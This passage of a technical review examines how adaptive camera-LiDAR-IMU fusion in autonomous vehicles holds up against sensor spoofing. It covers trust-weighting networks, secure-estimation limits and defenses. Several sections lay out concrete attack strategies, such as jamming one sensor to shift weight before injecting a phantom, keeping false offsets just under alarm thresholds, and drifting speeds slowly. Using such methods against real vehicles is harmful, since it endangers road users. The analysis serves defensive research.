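Learned attention is more flexible. TransFuser, a driving network, connects its camera and LiDAR branches with cross-attention, so features from one sensor determine how much weight the network gives each feature from the other. As Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, these weights do not track whether a sensor is working, so the effects of mud on a lens can spread through the combined features.

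*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five networks that combine a camera with radar, attacking one sensor at a time. It used eight camera attacks, mostly kinds of blur, and three radar attacks. Moderate camera attacks badly degraded both object detection and depth estimation, while the radar attacks did much less harm, especially to object detection.

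Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the networks' heavy dependence on camera features and partly to the filtering and confidence weighting that designers commonly apply to radar. The second explanation would support using reliability weights, but the experiment can't separate it from the first, because corrupting a sensor that contributes little does little harm however the network weights it.

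### VG-SAF: learning from recorded damage

Tao and colleagues designed their own network, VG-SAF, to estimate reliability explicitly. It takes an image from the front camera, a LiDAR map of the 32-metre square ahead of the car, and the next navigation goal. It outputs the next four positions the car should drive to.

The training data come from a simulator. Software then adds eight kinds of camera damage, including blackouts, mud, glare and motion blur, and five kinds of LiDAR damage, including a blocked wedge of the field of view and dust-like false returns. For each damaged frame, the software writes a mask M that records the damage at each pixel from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed), so nobody has to label anything by hand.

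Each sensor has its own perception network, which predicts what is at each pixel and a variance V for that prediction. Part of the training penalty has the same form as that of the inertial network in Super Odometry, so the network learns to predict a large variance where its errors are large. But error is not a reliable sign of damage, because the network can make a large error on a confusing but undamaged pixel and a small one on an easy pixel in a damaged image.

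Tao and colleagues therefore add a second term that ties the variance to the mask. The network processes each training frame twice, once clean and once damaged, and the target for the damaged copy is

ln V_damaged = ln V_clean + αM

The constant α is 3 for three of the four outputs and 4.6 for the LiDAR's object detector. The target variance at a destroyed pixel is therefore 20 times its clean value, or 100 times for the object detector. At a half-damaged pixel, the factors are 4.5 and 10. At an untouched pixel, the target is the clean variance.

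### From variance to trust weights

The variances now have to become weights. After rescaling them, the software divides each sensor's data into a coarse grid and gives each cell the largest variance found inside it. The LiDAR's grid has 64 cells, each four metres square. A local gate then reduces the weight of unreliable cells:

A = exp(−ηV)

Here η is a positive number that the network learns, separately for each sensor. A higher variance can only lower A.

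The gate acts within one sensor. To divide influence between the sensors, the software takes the lower quartile s of each sensor's cell variances, the value that a quarter of the cells fall below. It feeds both quartiles into a softmax, a function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1. The LiDAR's share is

t_L = exp(−κ_L s_L) / [exp(−κ_C s_C) + exp(−κ_L s_L)]

where κ_C and κ_L are two more learned numbers, for the camera and the LiDAR. Finally, the software replaces each share t with 0.15 + 0.7t, so that neither sensor ever has less than 15%. A cell's final weight is its sensor's share multiplied by its gate.

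For example, suppose that η is 0.2 and κ is 0.1 for both sensors, that undamaged cells have a variance of 2 and damaged cells a variance of 22, and that 80% of the LiDAR's cells are damaged.

| | Both sensors sound | LiDAR damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax share, camera and LiDAR | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Share after the 0.15 floor | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.77 and 0.23 |
| Final weight of a camera cell | 0.34 | 0.51 |
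| Final weight of a sound LiDAR cell | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Final weight of a damaged LiDAR cell | – | 0.003 |

The damaged cells have almost no influence, and the undamaged LiDAR cells count about half as much as before. If the damage covered only 60% of the cells, the lower quartile would come from an undamaged cell, so the shares would stay at 0.50 and only the gate would have an effect.

The floor exists because a badly degraded sensor's data may still contain something useful, such as a lane marking. It protects the sensor's overall share but not any particular cell, since the gate has no floor. Because of the floor, even a completely falsified sensor keeps a share of at least 15%.

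### Driving with damaged sensors

Tao and colleagues compared VG-SAF with TransFuser and with a network that gives both sensors equal weight. All three drove 36 simulated routes, averaging 1.5 km, with damage that lasted the whole route. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction, so a perfect drive scores 100. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

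| Damaged sensor | Equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 42.6 ± 5.9 |
| LiDAR | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 44.9 ± 5.4 |
| Both | 10.8 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 7.0 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

Equal weighting is clearly the worst. When the camera was damaged, it scored below a network that used only that camera (18.4), although the gap is within the noise.

VG-SAF's gain over TransFuser is less certain. With three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so the gains of 10.5 points for camera damage and 8.5 for LiDAR damage are a little under two standard errors. The gain of 13.7 points for damage to both is about two and a half. VG-SAF scored higher in all three cases, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. No run had both sensors undamaged, so the scores don't show whether the weighting worsens ordinary driving.

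To separate the effect of the gate from that of the trust shares, Tao and colleagues damaged about half of the data from both sensors and measured how far the planned positions were from the correct ones. The median error was about 1.3 m without any weights, 0.4 m with the trust shares alone and 0.3 m with the gate as well. The 1.3 m figure probably exaggerates the benefit of the weights, because they were switched off in a network that had trained with them. On clean data the weights average 0.50 for the camera and 0.25 for the LiDAR, so removing them makes the features reaching the later layers two to four times as strong as usual.

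The driving test used only the 13 types of damage seen in training, although the routes were new and some of the damage was more severe.

### The camera keeps its weight

VG-SAF reduces a sensor's trust share more when the LiDAR signal is lost than when the camera signal is lost. The LiDAR's share fell by 0.47, from about 0.5, when its signal was lost completely, while the camera's share fell by only 0.11 when its signal was lost.

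The final weights show the same imbalance. With 90% damage to the LiDAR, its average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01. With 90% damage to the camera, its average weight fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, about three quarters of normal. That was still above the undamaged LiDAR's 0.34, though weights on different features are not strictly comparable.

Tao and colleagues attribute this to the variances. A lost LiDAR signal raised the LiDAR's average variance to 58 times its clean value, and a lost camera signal raised the camera's to 37 times. The larger α for the LiDAR's object detector is one likely cause.

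When both sensors were damaged together, the camera's weight kept growing. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so if one sensor's weight falls, the other's must rise, however bad its data are. VG-SAF has a separate output for the uncertainty of the planned path, which is meant to rise when both sensors fail, but that output does not change the weights.

An attacker could exploit this without matching false data in two sensors. Jamming the LiDAR, which takes no precision, would shift weight to the camera, and the attacker could then put a false object in the image. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked camera–LiDAR fusion through the camera because it is cheaper to attack than the LiDAR. Nobody appears to have tried the two steps together on VG-SAF.

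### A phantom need not look damaged

Spoofing raises a more basic problem for VG-SAF, because the network's variance predicts only its own errors and damage of the kinds in the training data. A well-made phantom pedestrian consists of clean-looking LiDAR points in the shape of a person, without anything like mud, glare or a blocked wedge. Its variance should therefore stay close to a real pedestrian's, and its weight should stay high. Tao and colleagues did not test phantoms, so this is an inference from how they trained the network.

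Of the 13 damage types tested, dust-like false returns are the closest to spoofing. They raised the LiDAR's average variance to 3.2 times its clean value but lowered its trust share by only 0.02. Random specks are also much easier to recognize than a copied pedestrian.

Adding phantoms to the training damage, with a mask of 1 wherever one appears, would help only against crude phantoms, because each perception network receives data from a single sensor. If the false points faithfully copied those of a real pedestrian, the LiDAR network would get the same input with a mask of 1 in one frame and 0 in another, and it could not learn to tell the two apart.

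Because the two networks are separate, VG-SAF also never uses disagreement between the sensors to set its weights. If the LiDAR data contain a pedestrian and the image shows an empty road, each network can still produce a low variance for its own input, so both sensors keep their weight. The later layers are unlikely to detect the contradiction, because the software averages each sensor's features over its whole grid before combining them, which removes the link between a particular LiDAR cell and a particular patch of the image.

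So VG-SAF would probably miss both coordinated phantoms, like Khan and Hasan's, and uncoordinated ones. It may be worse at rejecting uncoordinated phantoms than the static networks Hallyburton and colleagues tested, three of which almost always rejected false LiDAR points that had no match in the image.

### Choosing a branch for each object

Other designs compare camera and LiDAR data near each candidate object, which should make contradictions easier to find. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, a detector with three decoders that turn features into detections. One decoder uses camera features, another uses LiDAR features and the third uses both. A small network called a router assigns each candidate to one decoder based on both sensors' features around it.

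Park and colleagues trained the router by entirely switching off the camera in a third of cases and the LiDAR in another third. In those cases, the correct choice was the decoder that did not need the missing sensor. They recorded where the router sent the candidates under various conditions.

| Condition | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 94% | 0% | 6% |
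| LiDAR lost | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Camera lost | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LiDAR points removed from objects | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |

The router responds strongly to the complete failures it trained on, but barely to subtler ones. In the fourth row, software removed the LiDAR points inside objects' boxes with a probability of 50%, which resembles the attack on Autoware. The router sent only 4 percentage points more of the candidates to the camera's decoder.

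MoME still performed well despite the missing points. Its mean average precision (mAP), a detection score out of 100, fell from 71.2 to 67.0. CMT, a similar detector with a single decoder, fell from 70.3 to 66.7, so routing contributed almost nothing. TransFusion, which proposes objects from LiDAR and uses the image to refine them, fell from 66.9 to 34.6. Against an attack that removes LiDAR points, the camera's ability to propose objects on its own seems to matter more than adaptive weights.

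*SARFusion* uses the same three branches and adds an estimate of conditions across the whole scene. In training, the network learns to match that estimate to a written description of the scene's weather and lighting. The paper reports a gain of 7.8 points in fog over CMT, the best competitor in its comparison, which it lists at 61.4. But Park and colleagues list CMT at 66.3, and the comparison leaves out MoME, which scored 67.9 in fog on the same benchmark. The gain over MoME is 1.3 points in both fog and snow, and 3.1 in strong sunlight.

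Routing can also discard the evidence that would expose an attack. If an attacker dazzles the camera and injects a phantom object into the LiDAR data, the data from the two sensors conflict. But when the camera was lost, MoME sent every candidate to the LiDAR decoder, which ignores the image. With that routing, the phantom has to fool only a LiDAR detector, which Hallyburton and colleagues found much easier to fool than most fusion networks.

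A weaker version of the attack might work without dazzling the camera. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes LiDAR attacks that use ordinary mirrors instead of lasers, and notes that a LiDAR object with no counterpart in the image resembles a harmless mismatch, such as one caused by a camera failing in low light. Routers are trained on such mismatches, where relying on the LiDAR keeps the training penalty low. At night, a router might therefore send a phantom object to the LiDAR branch. This too is an inference, as neither paper on routing includes a spoofing test.

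### Weights from divergence and from fixed maps

*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also uses three branches, for LiDAR damage, camera damage and damage to both, but blends them with continuous weights instead of using hard routing. It splits each sensor's features into a part shared by both sensors and a part specific to that sensor. The paper reports that the shared part often survives in one sensor when the other fails. Coordinated spoofing would make the false shared features match across the two sensors, so the split offers no obvious protection against it.

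The segmentation network in *Perception Beyond the Visible* sets its weights according to how far learned representations diverge. A phantom in only one sensor should increase divergence between the sensors, which would give this network a cue that VG-SAF lacks. However, the network responds to high uncertainty by giving image features less weight. That is sensible when the camera lens is dirty, but if the LiDAR is spoofed, it reduces the weight of the correct sensor. SA-LIVO has the same problem.

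Cao and colleagues take the opposite approach. They studied which sensor detects which objects, compiled the findings into a map of how reliable each sensor usually is, and added the map to four existing detectors through a small attention layer. Accuracy rose by up to 1.3 mAP after two to three GPU-hours of training. The map reflects past driving data and does not respond to a sensor's current condition, so it adds no adaptive fusion as defined here, and an attacker can't change it by dazzling a camera. But it also records where a detector is likely to depend on one sensor, which could help an attacker choose where to put a phantom. For instance, objects behind the car are much more LiDAR-dominant than those in front.

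None of these networks takes inertial data as an input, so the IMU does not affect how they weight the camera against the LiDAR.

### A test with attacks on the camera

*Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a security test of reliability weights in a detector. Its method runs each sensor's detector ten times on the same data, randomly switching off some of the detector's internal connections each time. If the ten results differ widely, the detection is uncertain. Another network uses the uncertainties from both sensors to adjust the confidence of each detection before fusion.

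They tested two versions on KITTI images that they had altered in two ways. One alteration added a small disturbance to the pixels, calculated to mislead a detector, and the other added a large spot of glare. The scores are average precision, out of 100, for cars in KITTI's moderate difficulty category.

| Version and condition | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First version, clean images | 81.9 | 81.9 |
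| First version, pixel disturbance | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| First version, glare | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| Second version, clean images | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Second version, pixel disturbance | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| Second version, glare | 78.3 | 80.3 |

The weights helped consistently against glare, which is a form of blinding. They improved one version by 2.4 points and the other by 0.1 against the pixel disturbance, which creates many false detections. The repeated runs also cut the speed of the camera's detector from about 40 frames a second to six.

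False detections generally had higher uncertainty than correct ones, especially in the camera, which is some evidence that false objects look less reliable than real ones. The LiDAR was less consistent. In dense fog, the position uncertainty of its false detections fell slightly, while the camera's rose sharply.

Lou and colleagues used genuine LiDAR data in both attacks, so they did not test a LiDAR phantom. They also did not design the pixel disturbance to keep the uncertainty low. An adaptive attacker could include the uncertainty score when calculating the disturbance and look for a false object on which all ten runs agree.

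## When the spoofed sensors agree with each other

Many adaptive systems rate a sensor by how well it agrees with the others. This works as long as most of the evidence is genuine, which is no longer the case under coordinated spoofing. Khan and colleagues point out that attackers can target the rule a fusion system uses to settle conflicts, making the system's redundancy a weakness.

### Two false speeds against a true one

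If the attacker falsifies the camera as well as the LiDAR in the earlier example of a car driving at 10 m/s, both sensors read 13.0 m/s, while dead reckoning from the inertial sensor still gives 10.1 m/s. The fixed weights used before then give an estimate of 12.8 m/s.

Reweighting makes the estimate worse when the camera and LiDAR are spoofed together. Covariance matching worked when only the LiDAR was false because the software compared each sensor with the other two. Now the inertial sensor is compared with two spoofed sensors that agree. Its speed differs from theirs by 2.9 m/s, so the software raises its σ from 0.3 to 2.9 m/s and cuts its weight from 11.1 to 0.12. The estimate moves to 13.0 m/s.

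Outlier rejection also fails. The inertial reading lies nine standard deviations from the other two, the largest residual of the three, so the software discards it first. The spoofed camera and LiDAR readings then agree perfectly, and nothing else triggers an alarm. The output has a stated standard error of 0.09 m/s but an actual error of 3 m/s.

A system that uses the inertial sensor as its reference does better. It compares the camera and the LiDAR with dead reckoning, finds both at least eight standard deviations off, raises an alarm and falls back on the dead-reckoning estimate of 10.1 m/s. That estimate is less precise, with a standard error that rises from 0.09 to 0.3 m/s and keeps growing. The system fails if sound or a fault corrupts the inertial sensor, because it then rejects two good sensors and keeps the bad one.

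A better formula for the weights would not help, because the readings 13.0, 13.0 and 10.1 fit two situations equally well. Either the car is moving at 10 m/s and an attacker has falsified two sensors, or it is moving at 13 m/s and the inertial sensor is wrong. Any rule that uses only these readings will be wrong in at least one of these situations. Choosing an anchor means assuming that a particular sensor is the hardest to falsify, and that assumption has to come from outside the data.

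### How many false sensors a system can correct

Control theorists have turned this argument into a general limit. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) consider a system whose state is a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. The state changes by a known linear rule, and each of p sensors measures a linear function of it without noise. The attacker picks a fixed set of s sensors and can make them read anything.

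Suppose only 2s sensors would give different readings for two different states, a and b. The attacker can split those sensors into two halves. If the true state is a, the attacker makes the first half read as they would in state b. If the true state is b, the attacker makes the second half read as they would in state a. In both cases the first half indicates b and the second half indicates a, so the computer receives identical data and cannot recover the state. Recovery is possible only if every pair of states differs on more than 2s sensors.

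A system can therefore recover its true state only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all linear systems with p sensors can tolerate the largest possible number of false ones, which is p/2 − 1, rounded up. That is one out of three, one out of four, or two out of five.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, show that the computer can recover a system's state despite s false sensors if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2s sensors. A system is observable if its sensor data over time determine its state. Having more than 2s sensors therefore does not guarantee recovery, because the sensors that remain may not determine the state.

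Once the computer has as many successive measurements as there are numbers in the state, more measurements cannot increase the number of false sensors it can correct. Averaging over time reduces noise, but it doesn't help the computer tell which of two internally consistent sets of readings is true.

Fawzi and colleagues also describe an optimal rule, which finds the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data. If any rule can correct s false sensors, this one can. Applied to the three speeds, it wrongly identifies the inertial sensor as false, because that explanation needs only one false sensor and the true explanation needs two. The rule gives the wrong answer when the attacker spoofs more sensors than assumed.

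### Applying the limit to three sensors

A vehicle with a camera, a LiDAR and an IMU can correct one false sensor only if the state can still be determined after removing any two sensors, which means each sensor must be able to determine it alone.

Rotation comes close to meeting that condition. The camera, the LiDAR and the gyroscope can each measure how far the car turned between two frames, if the gyroscope's bias is known. The system can then correct for one falsified sensor out of the three.

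These sensors do not provide enough independent measurements of absolute speed to identify a false one. An accelerometer measures only changes in speed, a single camera cannot determine scale, and a LiDAR cannot measure forward motion in a smooth tunnel. Suppose a stereo camera has read 10 m/s and a LiDAR 13 m/s since the start of a drive. The accelerometer has measured no change in speed, which is consistent with both readings, so the system cannot tell which sensor is false. If the LiDAR reading had jumped from 10 to 13 m/s halfway through the drive, the system could have used the accelerometer to rule out the jump. Dead reckoning supplied a third speed in the example above only because the software started from an earlier speed it trusted.

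What counts as one sensor also matters. A LiDAR produces hundreds of thousands of points per rotation and an IMU has six axes, so a designer could claim to have far more than three measurements. But an attacker who controls the LiDAR's output controls all of its points together. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this by allowing one sensor to have several outputs that an attacker corrupts as a group. A vote among LiDAR points, such as a robust loss, protects against a small injected cluster but not against a consistently falsified scan.

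These theorems assume linear systems, but a turning car is nonlinear. The limit still applies because the argument about two indistinguishable situations does not need linearity. The result that almost all systems reach the maximum, however, is not guaranteed to hold for a real vehicle.

### Detecting an attack without identifying the false sensor

Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, prove that a system can detect twice as many false sensors as it can correct. Detecting s false sensors requires the system to stay observable after losing any s sensors, while correcting them requires it to stay observable after losing any 2s. The table shows this for a quantity that each of three sensors can measure alone, such as rotation.

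| Falsified sensors | Can the system detect an attack? | Can it identify the genuine data? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Yes, if it can assume that no more than one is false |
| Two, with different false values | Yes | No, since all three disagree |
| Two, with the same false value | Yes | No, and a majority vote picks the false value |
| All three, with the same false value | No | No |

The first and third rows produce the same kind of data, with two sensors agreeing and one disagreeing. A system can therefore be confident that something is wrong, but not about which sensor is at fault. Adaptive fusion ignores this distinction when it lowers a sensor's weight solely because that sensor disagrees with the others.

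Noise weakens detection too. Lee and colleagues assume a known ceiling on every sensor's noise. Their software takes a plain average and raises an alarm if any sensor is further from it than √p times the ceiling, where p is the number of sensors. For the three speeds, a ceiling of 0.9 m/s, or three standard errors of the least precise sensor, gives an alarm limit of 1.56 m/s. The average of 13.0, 13.0 and 10.1 is 12.0, and the inertial reading is 1.9 away from it, so the alarm goes off. An attacker who controls two sensors and stays just inside the limit can still push the average off by as much as 2.5 m/s. The guarantee is sound, but in this example it permits an error almost as large as the attack it catches.

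Niazi and colleagues' algorithm can return several possible answers instead of choosing one. It converts each reading into the range of states that could have produced it, intersects the ranges of different groups of sensors, and keeps every non-empty intersection. It tolerates false data from all but one sensor, as long as the noise has known limits and the remaining data still determine the state. With ranges of three standard errors, the output for the speed example would be "between 9.2 and 11.0 m/s, or between 12.4 and 13.6 m/s". This includes the true speed, which a majority vote would miss.

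The algorithm also discards ranges that the system could not have reached since the previous step. If the car was doing about 10 m/s a tenth of a second ago and cannot gain more than 1 m/s in that time, then 13 m/s is impossible and the algorithm drops the false range. The attacker must therefore raise the false speed gradually, which keeps both ranges reachable and the output ambiguous. Niazi and colleagues work with linear models, and one of their examples is a three-storey building, so nobody has yet shown how wide the ranges would become with real camera and LiDAR data.

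A controller can sometimes act safely even when the sensor data fit several possible states. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, calculate every state that fits the data and then look for one command that is safe in all of them. A car that might be doing 10 or 13 m/s can leave enough room to stop from 13 m/s, but if it might be in either of two lanes, there may be no steering command that is safe in both. Their guarantee against all possible attacks therefore requires safety limits that do not depend on anything the attacker can make ambiguous. If losing some set of s sensors would make the system unobservable, the attack can be undetectable and infinitely many states can fit the data.

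### False motion contradicts the inertial sensor, but a phantom need not

If an attacker fakes a turn in both the camera and the LiDAR, the spoofed data conflicts with the gyroscope, which measures no turn. The IMU gives no direct evidence of objects, so it cannot expose a pedestrian faked in the same two sensors. With only the camera and LiDAR left, the formula gives zero correctable sensors. Comparing them in a single frame cannot expose a phantom that appears in both, like those simulated in *Cross-Modal Phantom*.

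Several frames give more information than one. PhyScout uses them to test a reported distance through motion parallax, which *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) describes as the effect that makes nearby objects appear to move faster than distant ones as the observer moves. The test needs the car's own motion, so it still depends indirectly on the inertial sensor.

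Suppose an attacker projects the figure of a pedestrian onto a wall 60 m ahead and injects LiDAR points that place the pedestrian 30 m ahead. The figure is 3.5 m tall, so it looks like a 1.75 m person at half the distance. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it appears 58 pixels tall. After the car drives 10 m closer in half a second, the wall is 50 m away and the figure has grown to 70 pixels. A real pedestrian at the claimed spot, now 20 m away, would have grown to 88 pixels.

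The two obvious ways for the attacker to move the LiDAR points both leave a trace. If the points stay at the same place on the road, the pedestrian appears to shrink from 1.75 m to 1.40 m in half a second. If the points move from 20 m to 25 m away to keep the height constant, the pedestrian appears to run away from the car at 10 m/s, about as fast as an Olympic sprinter.

In general, if the image comes from a fixed surface at distance D and the phantom starts at distance Z, a phantom of constant size has to move away at

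u = v(1 − Z/D)

where v is the speed of the car. To keep a pedestrian phantom at 30 m to a brisk 2 m/s, the attacker needs a surface no more than about 33 m away. A phantom car is much easier. A car doing 10 m/s is ordinary traffic, and it would still make a vehicle approaching at 20 m/s brake.

Sideways movement is weaker evidence. If the points stay at the same distance along the road and the figure started 67 pixels from the centre of the image, it would be at 80 pixels after half a second, while a stationary pedestrian would be at 100. A pedestrian walking slowly towards the centre, at 0.8 m/s, would produce the same 20-pixel difference.

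Parallax can therefore expose a phantom when its image comes from a fixed place, the car is moving, the attacker has not falsified the ego-motion estimate, and an object of that type could not move at the speed the phantom would need. An attacker can defeat this check by resizing the image in every frame to match the car's approach, which requires tracking the car closely, or by falsifying the data in software, where the calculation is easy.

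This argument rests on geometry alone, because no published experiment appears to have tested parallax against a phantom in both camera and LiDAR data. Two related defences check the LiDAR data alone. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposed using an object's motion to recognize false point clouds, arguing that defences based on a single scan ignore the history of the scene. *ADoPT* (2023) checks the consistency of individual points over time and reports better detection with fewer false alarms than earlier methods. But it targets false objects injected into a single frame, and mentions attacks that span several frames, which a coordinated attacker would want, only as a possible extension.

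A second camera is not a dependable substitute for movement. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a physical experiment with a commercial stereo camera that had a scratch on only one lens. The scratch caused a streak in the image, and the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 m ahead where the real surface was 21 m away. Movement should help expose this error because the scratch travels with the car. The false surface would stay about 2 m ahead at any speed, whereas a car at 20 m/s would hit a real wall at that distance within a tenth of a second. A LiDAR would also contradict the false surface, unless the attacker had spoofed the LiDAR too.

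### Errors large enough to harm and too small to identify

Coordination also lets an attacker cause a larger error without triggering the alarm. In the speed example, an anchored system with a limit of three standard deviations accepts a LiDAR reading up to 0.95 m/s away from dead reckoning. If the camera and the LiDAR are both that far off, the estimate shifts by 0.87 m/s, about twice the 0.43 m/s shift from spoofing the LiDAR alone. After ten seconds the position is off by nearly 9 m. A cumulative test would catch a constant offset of this size, so a careful attacker would use a smaller one.

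In *A switching Kalman filter approach to online mitigation and correction*, Mustaev, Galioto and colleagues (2024) studied how the size of a false signal affects the damage. Their filter tries to correct corrupted satellite positions instead of discarding them. One branch of the filter assumes that the positions are sound. At each step, the filter starts another branch, which assumes that corruption began at that moment and estimates the size and growth of the corruption along with the vehicle's motion. The filter keeps the most likely branches, based on how well they predict the measurements.

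Mustaev and colleagues simulated a drifting balloon 2,500 times and a space shuttle's re-entry 1,280 times, varying the noise and the size of the corruption. For the balloon, the filter found the start of a large constant or steadily growing error to within one time step in every run. The error in the estimated path was mostly highest for medium-sized corruption, because small corruption does little harm and the filter recognizes and removes large corruption. They say it is "possible" that corruption in this middle range is big enough to matter and still goes undetected.

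In individual runs with the same noise settings and constant error, the filter located corruption that started two hours into a five-hour flight to within a hundredth of an hour. When the corruption started after six minutes, the filter didn't find it until the flight was almost over. Mustaev and colleagues suggest that the filter was still too uncertain so early in the flight, which would make the first minutes after start-up a good time to attack.

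A bad correction can be worse than none. In five of the 36 shuttle runs that the paper lists individually, the filter placed the start of the corruption within 14 seconds of the truth, but its altitude errors were about three times the altitude. In several runs where it missed a slower corruption, the altitude errors were only 1% to 2%. Part of the reason may be that the simulated corruption stopped growing at 1,000 m, while the filter assumed that it would keep following a curve.

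The simulations did not include an attacker trying to evade the filter, and the inertial data were genuine. An attacker who knew the filter could deliberately aim for intermediate sizes. The study supports the idea that damage peaks at these sizes, but it gives no figures for a camera and a LiDAR.

### An attack that predicted the vehicle's motion

A false signal is hardest to notice when it departs only slightly from the vehicle's real movement. Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, showed this for satellite positioning. The check they defeated compares each reported position with the one predicted from the IMU. It divides the squared residual by the largest value allowed, so a result above 1 triggers an alarm.

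They assumed the attacker could attach a device to the vehicle. The device moves with the vehicle and has its own inertial sensor, so it can estimate what the vehicle's IMU is measuring without breaking into the vehicle's computer. It also accounts for how its earlier false positions affect the vehicle's estimate. Previous work had mostly assumed that an attacker would need precise radar or access to the vehicle's internal data.

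Jung and Yoon compared three versions of the attack. In the first, false positions based only on the second inertial sensor initially matched the vehicle's movement, then drifted away from it as the sensor's errors grew, and the test result rose far above 1. In the second, the device also allowed for its earlier influence, and the result stayed below 0.014, or below 0.5 with a large false offset added. The third and crudest version used a constant false position that ignored the vehicle's movement. It never crossed the threshold because the fused estimate kept moving towards the false position, but its accumulated error was large, so a cumulative test could have caught it.

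The experiment used two autopilot controllers of a type common on drones, connected by a radio link that carried position messages, and no satellite signals. It shows that a rough copy of a vehicle's inertial data can pass a standard check, but not that the attack works against a satellite receiver outdoors.

Applying the idea to cameras and LiDAR would be much harder, because the attacker would have to falsify a whole image and point cloud instead of a few numbers. Getting the device onto the vehicle is also difficult. The result still weakens one common argument for using the IMU as the anchor. Jung and Yoon note that defenders regard the IMU as the safest reference because an outsider cannot reach it, but here the attackers predicted its readings without tampering with it.

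### Changing what the attacker has to falsify

All the limits above depend on how many independent sources the attacker controls, so the useful defenses either protect a sensor from the attacker or add another.

Protecting the inertial sensor is the most worthwhile defense for ego-motion estimation. If the designer can be sure its readings are genuine, the two situations in the speed example are no longer equally plausible, and the system can reject any number of other sensors that contradict it. Designers might protect it by shielding it from sound or by using several units that resonate at different frequencies.

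A protected IMU still drifts. If the attacker makes the camera and LiDAR speeds creep upwards by 0.017 m/s every second, an estimator can mistake this for a tilt error of 0.1°, which has the same effect on an accelerometer. After three minutes the speed estimate is 3 m/s too high and the position estimate is about 275 m off. A better IMU slows this attack, but only a source that measures speed or position directly can stop it. A protected IMU also doesn't help against phantoms, for the reasons given above.

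Adding an independent sensor helps less than one might expect. The table assumes that each sensor can measure the quantity alone.

| Independent sensors | False sensors the system can correct | False sensors it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 2 |
| Four | 1 | 3 |
| Five | 2 | 4 |

Adding a wheel sensor that reads 10.0 m/s to the speed example would produce a tie, with two sensors at 13 m/s and two near 10 m/s. The system needs a fifth source to outvote the spoofed sensors. In a phantom attack, adding radar as a third sensor would reveal the contradiction, but the camera and LiDAR would still outvote it two to one. For the radar to affect the result, the designer has to let a single disagreeing sensor raise an alarm and accept false alarms when the radar misses a real pedestrian.

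The sensors also have to be independent in practice. Two cameras facing the same projected figure count as one sensor. The boards that Zhu and colleagues flew near a parked car hid it from camera, LiDAR and radar together, so a single attack would have counted as three falsified sensors.

Another defense is to vary the sensing signal unpredictably, as newer LiDARs already do with their pulses. If this works reliably, a phantom object meant to fool both sensors appears only to the camera, and the two sensors contradict each other again. Cameras are harder to protect this way because they emit no signal. Randomizing when the camera captures each frame might disrupt an attacker who has to synchronize with it, but would not affect a steadily projected image.

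Porter and colleagues tested dynamic watermarking, which applies the same principle to the vehicle's own movement. Its random commands cause small movements, and false camera and LiDAR data that follow a planned path would lack them. Jung and Yoon's attached device might get around this, because it would move with the vehicle and measure the random movements. The delay in copying them would still be a weakness, and neither team tested the device against watermarking.

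None of these physical measures stops an attacker who changes the data after they leave the sensors. Against such attacks, Niazi and colleagues point to work on cryptographic authentication, in which the software periodically verifies that the data come from the sensor. They warn that this takes computing time that a real-time controller may not have. Authentication also cannot detect false light or sound, because a spoofed LiDAR signs false points the same way it signs true ones.

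## Acting on an alarm

When the software raises an alarm, it can reduce the suspect sensor's trust weight, exclude the sensor, switch to dead reckoning, or stop the vehicle. Each step leaves the attacker less influence than the one before but is more disruptive if the alarm is false.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Remaining risk if the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the sensor's weight | A slightly less precise estimate | The false data keep some influence |
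| Exclude the sensor | The loss of a good sensor | The software may exclude the wrong one |
| Run on dead reckoning | A position error that grows every second | The inertial sensor may be false too |
| Stop | A blocked lane and a possible collision from behind | The vehicle may stop within the attacker's range |

The adaptive estimators described earlier reduce sensor weights continuously, without waiting for an alarm. Excluding a sensor is harder because the software must first identify which one is spoofed. Some recovery methods skip this step by assuming that the attacker controls every sensor. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) describes a drone experiment in which this assumption made one method overly cautious, because only some of the sensors were spoofed. The paper proposes identifying the spoofed sensors first and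 tailoring the recovery to them.

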